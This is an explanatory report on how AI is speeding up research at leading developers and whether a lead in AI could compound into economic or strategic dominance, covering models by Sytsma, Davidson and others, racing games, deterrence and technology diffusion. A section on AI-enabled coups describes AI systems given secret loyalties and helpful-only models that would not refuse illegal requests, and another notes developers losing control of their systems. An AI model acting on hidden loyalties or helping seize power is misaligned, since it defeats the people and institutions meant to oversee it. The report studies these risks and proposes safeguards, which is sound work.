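Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, and that the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter as in 2024. In March, 130 research staff compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI, and the median estimate was about four times as much.

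Anthropic warns that both figures probably exaggerate the gain. Engineers can add more lines of code without achieving more, and people judge their own speed badly. In an earlier trial by METR, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. For a related reason, a survey by METR (2026) distinguishes speed from value. AI may make a task 20 times as fast, but the gain in value is much less than 20 times if nobody would have bothered with the task before.

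Thomas Kwa of METR estimated how much eight times as much code increases research output. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI has not sped up their other work. Under a standard economic formula, their total output is then √8, or about 2.8, times as large. The result hardly changes if coding and other work are somewhat harder or easier to substitute for each other. They must be substitutable to some degree, because otherwise the amount of useful code could at most have doubled.

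Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree. If AI writes nearly twice as many lines as a person would for the same purpose, the figure falls to about two.

If each researcher produces 2.5 times as much, research as a whole speeds up by less, because the number of chips hasn't grown to match. Kwa uses a formula suggested by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. With 2.5 times the labour and the same computing, research goes about 1.7 times as fast.

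| What became faster or larger | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Code added per engineer at Anthropic, compared with 2024 | 8 times |
| Output at Anthropic, by researchers' own estimates | 4 times |
| Output per researcher at Anthropic, according to Kwa | about 2.5 times |
| Engineering work at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *My picture of the present in AI* | 1.6 times |
| Overall pace of research, from Kwa's estimate and Greenblatt's formula | about 1.7 times |

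With a speed-up of 1.7, a rival four months behind lacks a little under seven months of progress at the old pace, compared with 20 months if the speed-up were five. By the same formula, a developer would have to make its researchers about 19 times as productive to do research five times as fast with the same chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, similarly judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which suggests that the effect has grown.

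People still mostly decide what to research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its agents did 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. The company says it now has an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Over six months, people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

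Anthropic's tests show a similar difference between carrying out research and directing it. In one test, Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 the best Claude model made it about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Anthropic also collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked Claude what it would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Claude's suggestion to what the researcher did 64% of the time, up from 51% five months earlier. This is progress, but Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so the result doesn't show that Claude has better judgment in general.

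Greenblatt's formula also suggests that Anthropic's research would become at most about 20% faster if the company moved all the computing power that serves its customers, less than a third of its total, to research. Tripling its total computing power, which Kwa gives as the current yearly growth, would make research about 64% faster. A developer that gave up its customers and could then no longer afford to expand would therefore lose much more speed than it gained.

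### When a lead feeds on the economy

A developer or country could also extend its lead by using AI widely and investing the proceeds. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) says a lead becomes a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening it and the follower can no longer restore the balance. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, which is the ability to dominate the world, Sytsma's term describes income. Sytsma leaves open how far a country could turn that income into military or political power.

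His model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them:

- *x* is the gap in technology, or how good each side's AI is.
- *z* is the gap in deployment, or how much each side uses AI in its economy.
- *h* is the gap in hardware, or how much computing equipment each side has to run AI.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. Zero means the two sides are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. The leader begins with a temporary head start in all three. Once that has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

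change in *x* = λ₁*x* + β × (the smaller of *z* and *h*)

change in *z* = ρ*x* + λ₂*z* − τ × (the amount by which *z* exceeds *h*, if it does)

change in *h* = μ*y* + λ₃*h*

The three λs describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative λ shrinks the gap as the follower copies the leader, and a positive one makes the gap grow faster the larger it gets. The other parameters link the gaps. β measures how much a country improves its AI by using it, and ρ measures how strongly better AI leads to wider use. Income, *y*, pays for hardware at a rate set by μ, and τ measures how much a shortage of hardware slows deployment.

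#### The condition for a growing lead

If hardware is plentiful, only technology and deployment matter:

change in *x* = λ₁*x* + β*z*

change in *z* = ρ*x* + λ₂*z*

Suppose that both λs are negative, so each gap would close if left alone. The technology gap can hold steady or grow only if βz is at least as large as the loss from catching up, which means that *z* must be at least |λ₁|/β times *x*. By the same reasoning, the deployment gap holds steady or grows only if *x* is at least |λ₂|/ρ times *z*. Both can be true only if |λ₁|/β multiplied by |λ₂|/ρ is no more than 1. A lead therefore compounds when

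β × ρ > λ₁ × λ₂

For example, if both λs are −0.2, each gap would shrink by about 20% a year on its own. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than the product of the λs, 0.04, so the lead disappears. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, so the lead grows. When the two gaps are equal, feedback adds 0.1 or 0.3 to each gap's yearly rate of −0.2, so the gaps shrink by about 10% a year in the first case and grow by about 10% a year in the second.

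Because the gaps are logarithms, 10% a year matters more than it sounds. Suppose that the leader starts 1.5 times ahead in both technology and deployment. If investment adjusts quickly, the model gives it 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times the follower's income per person. The ratio then changes as follows:

| Years later | Both feedbacks 0.1 | Both feedbacks 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 times | 2.25 times |
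| 7 | 1.5 times | 5.1 times |
| 14 | 1.2 times | 27 times |
| 20 | 1.1 times | about 400 times |

This feedback does not require recursive self-improvement, but a company that keeps its best AI to itself would find it hard to benefit from. Such a company deploys its AI less widely than a rival that sells to everyone, so *z* is negative and the feedback helps the rival. With β at 0.3 and λ₁ at −0.2, a company that is 65% ahead in technology but equally far behind in deployment loses its technology lead two and a half times as fast as it would if both companies deployed their AI equally widely.

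If λ₁ is positive, the condition always holds, because λ₁ × λ₂ is negative and β × ρ is not. In this case, better AI widens the technology gap directly, so even a leader with few users can pull ahead. Sytsma's model represents recursive self-improvement this way.

#### Hardware as a brake and a moat

A fast-growing lead in deployment eventually runs short of chips, data centres or electricity. Technology then improves only as fast as new hardware allows, and the leader pulls away only if it invests enough of its income. The condition becomes

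β × μ > λ₁ × (λ₃ + μ)

One of Sytsma's illustrative cases sets all three λs at −0.15, β at 0.2, ρ at 0.4 and μ at 0.05. With plentiful hardware, the lead grows because β × ρ is 0.08, more than the required 0.0225. With scarce hardware, the lead eventually shrinks because β × μ is 0.01, less than the required 0.015. If the leader raised μ to 0.07, the lead would grow even with scarce hardware. In Sytsma's calibration, that means spending about 7% of national income each year on AI infrastructure instead of 5%. Either figure is far higher than current spending on cloud computing, which is a few tenths of a percent of world output.

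A country could therefore pull ahead economically even if its AI were better only briefly. Sytsma's shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives the example of DeepSeek, whose R1 model appeared to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost. A rival can close a technology gap quickly by copying or improving a method, but it would still have to build data centres.

### Sytsma's simulations

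Nobody knows the right values for most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted three, six, 12 or 24 months. Capital adjusted quickly to differences in productivity in half the runs and slowly in the rest.

In about 21% of the runs, the two economies converged. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the gap grew slowly, and the leader ended up with about 1.3 times the follower's income on average. A longer head start barely changed how many runs converged, but it made extreme gaps more common. When capital adjusted quickly, 46% of runs reached a 100-fold gap after a three-month head start, and 62% did after a 24-month one.

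Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had self-reinforcing technology. Investment in hardware drove another 80. Feedback between technology and deployment drove only two, because a leader that deploys AI quickly usually runs short of hardware. The runs with self-reinforcing technology typically took about ten years to get there, and the fastest took three. The others typically took about 14.5 years.

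Sytsma then tested what the follower could do if it acted once the leader had five times its income. A policy that he calls full-stack denial restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure to slow both its research and its use of AI. Ecosystem containment tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchases. The table gives the share of 100-fold gaps that each policy prevented within 20 years:

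| Policy | Strength | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| | Medium | 6% | 67% |
| | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

When strong denial failed to prevent a 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by about 1.3 years on average if the technology was self-reinforcing and by about seven years if it was not. Earlier action worked better when the technology was self-reinforcing. In that case, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme gaps if the follower acted soon enough.

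Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this less clearly for extreme gaps that grow without self-reinforcing technology. Strong denial prevents 93% of these gaps even when the follower waits until the gap is fivefold to act, so a weaker policy could do only slightly better, no matter how early it began. The percentages for these cases also come from only about 80 runs.

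### How much the simulations prove

The 96% figure depends heavily on how Sytsma chose the parameters. He drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62.5% of the runs had a positive value, which means they assumed self-reinforcing technology from the start. The lead grows in all of those runs. The reported percentages are shares of runs, not probabilities, and Sytsma says they are not forecasts.

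The results can still be useful to someone with a different view of how likely self-reinforcement is. About 2,500 runs should have had a positive λ₁, and 78% of that number reached a 100-fold gap. Of the remaining 1,500 or so, about 5% did. Someone who gives self-reinforcement a one-in-ten chance would put the probability of a 100-fold gap at 13% instead of 51%. The 13% still depends on the ranges for the other parameters, including β and ρ, which Sytsma drew from between 0 and 1 because no evidence narrowed them.

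The 12% success rate of strong denial also depends heavily on his settings. Strong denial reduces λ₁ by 0.06, so it makes λ₁ negative only if λ₁ started below 0.06, and those values make up 12% of the positive range. The two percentages match partly by coincidence, because the policy also changes other parameters and high values of λ₁ lead to extreme gaps more often. A policy that halved the speed of the leader's research might do much better, but the simulations did not include one.

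Sytsma based the upper limit of 0.50 on Eth and Davidson's work. Software efficiency doubles about every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. If automated research makes the leader's software progress four times as fast, the leader gains an extra 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 a year. Sytsma assumed that only half of software progress matters for technology in general and that a quarter of the advantage survives copying, which leaves about 0.53.

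However, 0.53 is the amount by which the gap grows each year, while the model calculates that growth by multiplying λ₁ by the existing gap. The two methods agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Above that ratio, the model makes the lead grow faster than the calculation supports. If the leader's technology were 100 times as good, λ₁ = 0.5 would add 2.3 a year to the gap. An accelerating software explosion might justify such growth, but only if *r* stays above 1 for long enough.

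The model also holds all its parameters constant for 20 years. In practice, a follower with 5% of the leader's income would have far more left to copy than one with 80%, and would probably try harder. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the lead would level off at a very large size instead of growing forever. The model leaves out alliances and other countries, although a follower facing a fivefold gap would have good reason to look for partners.

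#### AI workers and human workers

In the main version of the model, AI can replace human labour perfectly. If each AI worker is as productive as one person, ten AI workers per person give a country 11 times the labour it had before, and doubling the number of AI workers always doubles the labour they supply. A country could then keep growing by adding AI workers and the capital they need, because no job would require a person.

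Many jobs may not work this way, at least at first. An AI system might design a hospital in an afternoon, but the hospital would still need builders, inspectors and nurses. Economists measure how easily one kind of work replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, which is infinite for perfect substitutes and below 1 when a shortage of either kind limits how much can be gained by adding more of the other.

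Suppose the follower has one AI worker per person. If AI workers substitute perfectly for people, a leader with ten per person has 5.5 times as much effective labour, and a leader with 1,000 per person has about 500 times as much. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the formula Sytsma uses for imperfect substitution reduces these multiples to 1.8 and just under 2. The leader could never have more than twice the follower's effective labour, however many AI workers it added, because it would be short of people.

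Sytsma argues that if AI is an imperfect substitute for human workers, a lead grows at a different speed but may still become a decisive economic advantage. In his equations, this holds even when a shortage of either AI or human workers limits what the other can produce, because better technology also raises human workers' output. A self-reinforcing technology gap can then make the income gap grow without limit. But this assumes that a leader's progress in AI also makes its builders and nurses more productive. If that progress mostly makes AI researchers more productive, a developer could be years ahead in AI while its country's income was only modestly higher than a rival's.

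## What a developer could do with its lead

A developer that is years ahead of everyone else in AI could be extremely rich and still have to obey the law. A decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's sense, has to be large enough for "complete world domination". A government that could take over the world but chose not to would still have such an advantage.

Market power is much weaker. It lets a company charge more than it could if customers had good alternatives, but the company still has to follow rules that somebody else enforces. Standard Oil refined about 90% of America's oil at its height, but in 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order to break it up.

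A temporary military edge is also not enough for lasting dominance if rivals can survive it and catch up. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and readers in a discussion KatjaGrace hosted disagreed about whether it could have used them to dominate the world. One thought it could have, by attacking Soviet cities and building more bombs while the country was in disarray. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. KatjaGrace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group inside the bomb project would have found it hard. Likewise, a company that gives its country a lead in AI can't necessarily use that lead itself.

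### From better AI to domination

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe a "dominance doctrine", the belief that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The argument has several steps, and most of them need more than AI:

| Step | What the leader needs besides AI |
|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research, and the lead grows | Chips, electricity and time for experiments |
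| AI designs far better weapons and defences | Laboratories, materials and places to test |
| The leader produces them in large numbers | Factories, raw materials, and workers or robots |
| The leader disarms its rivals, or threatens to, and stops their AI projects | Armed forces, and either legal authority or the means to ignore the law |
| The leader keeps its rivals from recovering | Years of control at home and abroad |

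A private developer already has most of what the first step requires, but very little of what the other steps require. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025) doubt that a leader could manufacture weapons fast enough while robotics progresses slowly, since military strength depends largely on how many of the most important weapons a side has. They also question whether a small capability gap would be enough. Very advanced AI might easily defeat an opponent with today's AI but give no decisive advantage over one that is only slightly behind.

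Cyberattacks require less manufacturing than other military options, so they may be the most realistic one for a company. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that few cyberattacks have done severe, targeted damage, even in wars involving states with strong hacking abilities. AI might change that, but it might help defenders just as much.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who imagines robot factories building thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. But the political scientist James Fearon argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI will provide neither a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power nor a perfect defence. His reasons are that nobody can rehearse such an attack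 realistically and that the defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its systems from outside networks.

Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and the leader has a 99% chance of stopping each one. On average three will get through, and the chance of stopping them all is only about 5%. With 99.9% reliability that chance rises to 74%, which still leaves about a one-in-four chance of losing at least one city. These figures assume that interceptions fail independently, but a decoy that fools one interceptor may fool thousands of identical ones. Fearon's objection therefore remains strong even if interceptors become very cheap.

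The leader also has to stay in control of its own AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion, the most likely source of a very large lead, would make developers more likely to lose control of their systems. If they lost control, no human group would have a decisive strategic advantage.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might become dominant without attacking anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether the country leading in AI could grow until it produced more than 99% of the world's output.

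At present, a rich country can't quickly turn its income into more workers. If AI and robots could do all kinds of work, it could spend its output on more of them, and they would produce still more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much. He illustrates the possibility with the formula

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

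where *Y*₀ is the economy's starting size, *t* is the number of years and *k* sets how strongly size affects growth. An economy of size *Y* grows at a rate of *kY* a year. If *k* is 0.01, an economy of size 2 starts out growing at 2% a year and an economy of size 1 at 1%:

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
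| 45 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 |

With ordinary exponential growth at a shared rate, the ratio would have stayed at 2. In year 50 the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, so it can only describe growth until some resource runs short. Davidson estimates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly all of it, whereas in recent history it has doubled about every 30 years. He thinks the most advanced technology possible might allow it to double in weeks.

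#### Trade and self-sufficiency

The formula treats each country as if it grew on its own, but countries that trade grow partly together. If three economies of size 1 formed a single trading bloc, the bloc would start at 3 and reach 30 by year 30, while the economy that started at 2 would reach only 5. A country therefore needs more than half of the world's output to outgrow everyone else combined, and the United States has about a quarter.

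Davidson thinks AI could raise the United States' share of world output above half. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. He calculates that if American output rose from one-third of everyone else's to eight-thirds, also an eightfold increase, the United States would produce about 70% of the world's output. The comparison is generous, because Britain started from a tiny share. Even around 1870, it produced only about 9% of the world's output, by the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates. An alliance is an easier route to a majority, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half.

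No country makes everything it needs, however. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, which the United States would have to reinvent if it stopped trading. Davidson supposes that a sudden break in trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. Recovery would take nearly 50 years at today's growth rates, about 19 months if output doubled every year, and 11 days if it doubled every week. A leader that expected such rapid growth might accept the loss, threaten to stop trading to get better terms, or reduce its dependence gradually. Davidson is therefore not convinced by this objection, but his reply works only if growth is already extraordinarily fast.

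#### Copying

Davidson takes technological diffusion more seriously. The leader has to discover new technology, while others can copy it, as Japan and China did during their rapid growth in the twentieth century. Even a government that guards its laboratories would struggle to stop every foreign buyer from taking apart a robot to see how it works.

American AI companies would also have strong reasons to help other countries grow. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so the companies would earn more if their AI could direct those too. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling workers in Germany how to use existing machines to build better robots, which would then build the next generation there. If several American companies competed for the work, German manufacturers might keep most of the profit. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid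 sales that make its own companies and citizens richer.

How quickly others can copy the leader's technology depends partly on which AI they can use. If that technology advances 100 times as fast as today, and a German company without advanced AI needs a year to reproduce a new robot, the copy will be behind by what would be a century of progress at today's pace. If the company can rent the leader's AI, copying may speed up as much as invention does. Keeping AI exclusive therefore slows copying, but the leader also loses the use of German factories.

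#### The danger of setting an example

A coalition that could outgrow everyone else might still decide not to try, because its members could fear being left behind themselves later. If 51 of 100 equally rich people trade only with one another and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson gives several reasons why this fear might not stop them, and finds two especially convincing. A shared ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, could hold a coalition together, and a single country's government could prevent part of its economy from breaking away.

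He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led alliance that extends its export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian states. He doesn't know how much effort this would take or whether anyone would make it.

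A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output took 90% of the solar system's energy, it could keep that share even after others had copied all its technology. It is less clear whether a country with 60% of output could take much more than 60% of those resources, since others would have strong reasons to resist.

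### Could one company do it?

Davidson considers it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, which it might get by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then control nearly all of the world's high-quality thinking, but would still need machines to turn that thinking into goods.

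Suppose the developer acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and robots, and has nine months before a rival catches up. If that capital doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. If it doubles once a year, which is about what Davidson expected soon after AGI, the developer has about $1.7 trillion after nine months. It would need more than eight and a half years to pass $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything in the meantime.

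Davidson later revised the argument. He now thinks the relevant technology is the AI that would exist just after a software intelligence explosion, which would be far more capable than the first AGI, so he considers sufficiently fast doubling more plausible than before. His argument now depends on that explosion happening, and the first self-reproducing factory would still have to be built by ordinary means, however good its design.

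The developer would also struggle to find the first trillion dollars, which by Mowshowitz's calculation is more than seven times the cash Anthropic has left. Suppliers such as ASML could demand a large share of the profits or wait for the second developer to make a better offer. But Davidson points out that a company can coordinate its actions better than a country can, so it could more easily refuse sales that help others catch up.

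In a 2014 discussion hosted by KatjaGrace, Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. AI companies have since grown, so they would need a smaller increase. One that spends $40 billion a year would have to become 250 times as productive to match the same $10 trillion of effective spending. A commenter objected that a project would only have to overpower the world's armies, which are a small part of the economy, or could steal what it didn't produce. Christiano replied that AI seemed better suited to production than to war, so armed states were more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than to lose their own to it.

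### Seizing power from inside

If a small group could take control of a government that already has an army, it would not need to overpower one. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who try to seize power illegally have always needed soldiers, officials and others to cooperate, some of whom refuse. If AI systems did these people's work, a leader would need far fewer of them to cooperate.

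Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three causes of risk. AI systems could be openly loyal to a head of government or a chief executive instead of to the law. Someone who helped build them could give them a secret loyalty, which would remain when other institutions adopted the systems. And a few people could have exclusive access to systems that are much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design.

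Hoarding creates the third danger directly. If a company's leaders can use thousands of copies of its best model to pursue a political aim, the courts, legislature and press have nothing comparable to help them notice and respond. Hoarding also makes secret loyalties harder to find, because fewer people examine the system. Developers' "helpful-only" models are a particular concern because they would not refuse an illegal request.

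The proposed safeguards make AI systems and their users answerable to more people. Developers and governments can adopt rules that forbid AI from helping anyone seize power, train systems to follow those rules, and have outside experts test for hidden loyalties. They can also prevent any single executive or official from using the most capable systems without others seeing what they do. Governments can require military AI to obey the law over any individual's orders, and developers can share powerful capabilities with several independent institutions.

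These measures would be useful even if the risk is small, because most of them also protect against ordinary fraud and abuse. But a developer's leaders can weaken rules they wrote themselves, so the outside checks matter most. The danger is greater where the army and civil service already depend on AI. A company that controls a very capable model but no weapons or government systems still needs many people to carry out its plans.

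### What others could do about it

Governments have good reason to step in before a developer becomes that powerful. According to KatjaGrace's summary of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expected large states that foresaw an intelligence explosion to monitor the leading projects or take them over. He thought a small project designed to be secret from the start might escape their notice. The leading AI companies of 2026 have thousands of employees and enormous data centres, so they are too large to hide, but officials may still misjudge what happens inside them.

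Governments can act quickly, as the order that took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026 showed. But that order restricted who could use the models outside the company, so a similar one would have little effect on a developer with no customers. Taking over a company is legally harder. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it. Much of an AI developer's lead could pass in that time. A takeover would also transfer the lead to the government rather than end it, which could increase the danger of a coup by officials.

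Other countries can restrict what they sell to the leader. The Netherlands could withhold ASML's machines, for example, and China restricted exports of seven rare earth metals in April 2025. In Sytsma's simulations, such measures usually failed against a self-reinforcing lead, so countries would probably have to impose them early.

#### Sabotage and attack

A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage may consider sabotage or even missile strikes on data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues to turn this threat into a stable system of deterrence, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Each major power would know that others would disable any project aimed at superintelligence, so none would gain by racing to build it. Rivals would try covert sabotage or cyberattacks first and use force only as a last resort.

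Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves study but would probably be temporary. As algorithms and chips improve, developers will eventually be able to reach the same capability with less conspicuous data centres. Better security could also make deterrence more dangerous. If a state can no longer disable a rival's project by hacking it, its only remaining threat may be a missile strike, which might hit the wrong building if the rival has hidden the project.

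Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, considers how a leader could prevent such attacks. It could protect or conceal its facilities, threaten retaliation, or offer rivals information and shared technology to give them less reason to attack. Threats work poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. Mueller also stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so a state might attack to prevent a disarming first strike that Fearon considers impossible.

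Secrecy therefore protects a hoarded system while rivals know nothing about it, since they have no reason to attack. Once they hear rumours but can't tell whether the lead is two months or two years, secrecy can make an attack more likely, because they may assume the worst. Sarah Kreps argues that this uncertainty is the main danger, and that a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is itself dangerous, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Openness about capabilities would address Kreps's concern without requiring anyone to go faster, as long as rivals believed what they were told.

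### A lead as time for safety

A leader can also use its head start to slow down. In his paper on openness, Bostrom considers a control method that takes six months to design and test after the rest of an AI system is finished. A developer eight months ahead could do this work and still finish two months before its rival, but one only four months ahead would finish two months after a rival that skipped the work and might be less careful. Anthropic made the same choice on a small scale when it delayed pretraining by six weeks.

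Some safety measures might make a system less effective rather than delay it. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If software efficiency doubles every six months, as it has recently, a developer would need more than three years of progress to make up the difference. Few developers are likely to have a lead that long, so a measure that slows a system this much would probably require an agreement with rivals, or a leader strong enough to stop them.

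Bostrom concludes that sharing research involves a tradeoff between safety and the risk of concentrated power. Sharing brings competitors closer together, which makes it harder for the leader to pause, but it also makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Hoarding research can give the leader enough time for careful safety work, but a lead that long is also more useful to someone who wants to dominate others, and outsiders may not know which use the leader has in mind.

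#### When to race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, models the decision to race. Two countries each choose cautious or accelerated development. The first to build AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c*, which represents the danger of a catastrophe. The countries are equally likely to win if they make the same choice, but if only one accelerates, the cautious one wins with a probability *x* of less than half.

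If the rival is cautious, accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. It therefore pays if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2. The left side is then 0.3 × 80 = 24. The table shows what a country can expect to receive if the cost is 10 or 30:

| Cost | Country's choice | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
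| 10 | Cautious | 60 | 26 |
| | Accelerated | 74 | 50 |
| 30 | Cautious | 60 | 6 |
| | Accelerated | 54 | 30 |

With a cost of 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each if both had been cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 30, a country does better by being cautious if its rival is cautious too. But if it expects the rival to accelerate, it should still accelerate, because it would get 30 that way and only 6 by being cautious.

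Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is less attractive than its supporters think, because winning brings smaller benefits, which reduces *A*, and a race creates more ways for things to go badly wrong, which increases *c*. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that real countries may disagree about the risks. They also acknowledge that the second country to build AGI might gain by learning from the first, in which case *B* could be larger than *A* and racing to be first would make no sense.

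In the model, both countries start level, but a head start can change the result. Suppose a leader has an 80% chance of winning if both are cautious and a 95% chance if it alone accelerates. Accelerating then gains it only 0.15 × 80 = 12, compared with 24 for a country that starts level. If the cost is 20, two level countries would be tempted to race, but this leader would not.

The leader can risk being cautious only while it expects its rival to be cautious too. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasise ways for each country to check what the other is doing. A developer that hides its best system makes such checks very difficult, so its rival may speed up even if the developer has paused development to work on safety.

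## How broad access turns into economic change

Once a developer sells its AI, or a rival catches up and sells its own, other organisations can use the technology, but their output may not rise for years. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first holder to other producers and users, has four stages that people often confuse. A firm has access when it could use a system at a price it can afford. It has adopted the system when some of its staff use it for work, and it uses the system intensively when it relies on it for much of its work. Its output rises only in the fourth stage, when it produces more, or better, with the same people and equipment.

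### One firm, four stages

Suppose an insurance company has 80 claims handlers and 20 reviewers. A handler spends eight hours on each claim: four hours reading files and writing letters, and four hours inspecting the damage and talking to the customer. A reviewer then spends two hours checking the result. In a 40-hour week, the handlers can finish 400 claims, which is also the most the reviewers can check.

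A new AI system that can read the files and draft the letters goes on sale, and the company has access that day. The company adopts it a few months later, after the lawyers have decided which customer records it may process, and at first a few claims handlers use it to polish their letters. To use it intensively, the company has to connect it to the claims archive, much of which is scanned paper, and the handlers have to learn which drafts they can trust. Reading and writing then take a handler half an hour per claim instead of four hours.

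The handlers could now finish about 710 claims a week, but the reviewers can still check only 400, so the company settles no more claims than before. To benefit, it has to retrain 11 handlers as reviewers. It can then settle about 613 claims a week, or 53% more. This raises output only if the company has more claims to settle, or other useful work for the people it no longer needs.

A better model would add little. Even if reading and writing took no time, inspections, conversations and reviews would still take six hours per claim, which would limit output to about 667 claims a week. Most of the gain comes from the archive, the training and the new reviewers. These are complementary investments, meaning the new skills, equipment and organisation a firm needs before a technology raises its output.

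### Why earlier technologies took decades

The economic historian Paul David described the same problem in American factories in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned an overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use cheaper single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

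These changes required new buildings, and few owners wanted to scrap old ones that still worked. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, and their share did not reach half until about 1920. David linked roughly half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to electric motors.

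Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured such delays more widely in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), using data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag was more than a century for steam and motor ships but less than 20 years for personal computers, so the average is a poor forecast for AI. The lag also ends when a technology arrives in a country, which is before it changes the economy.

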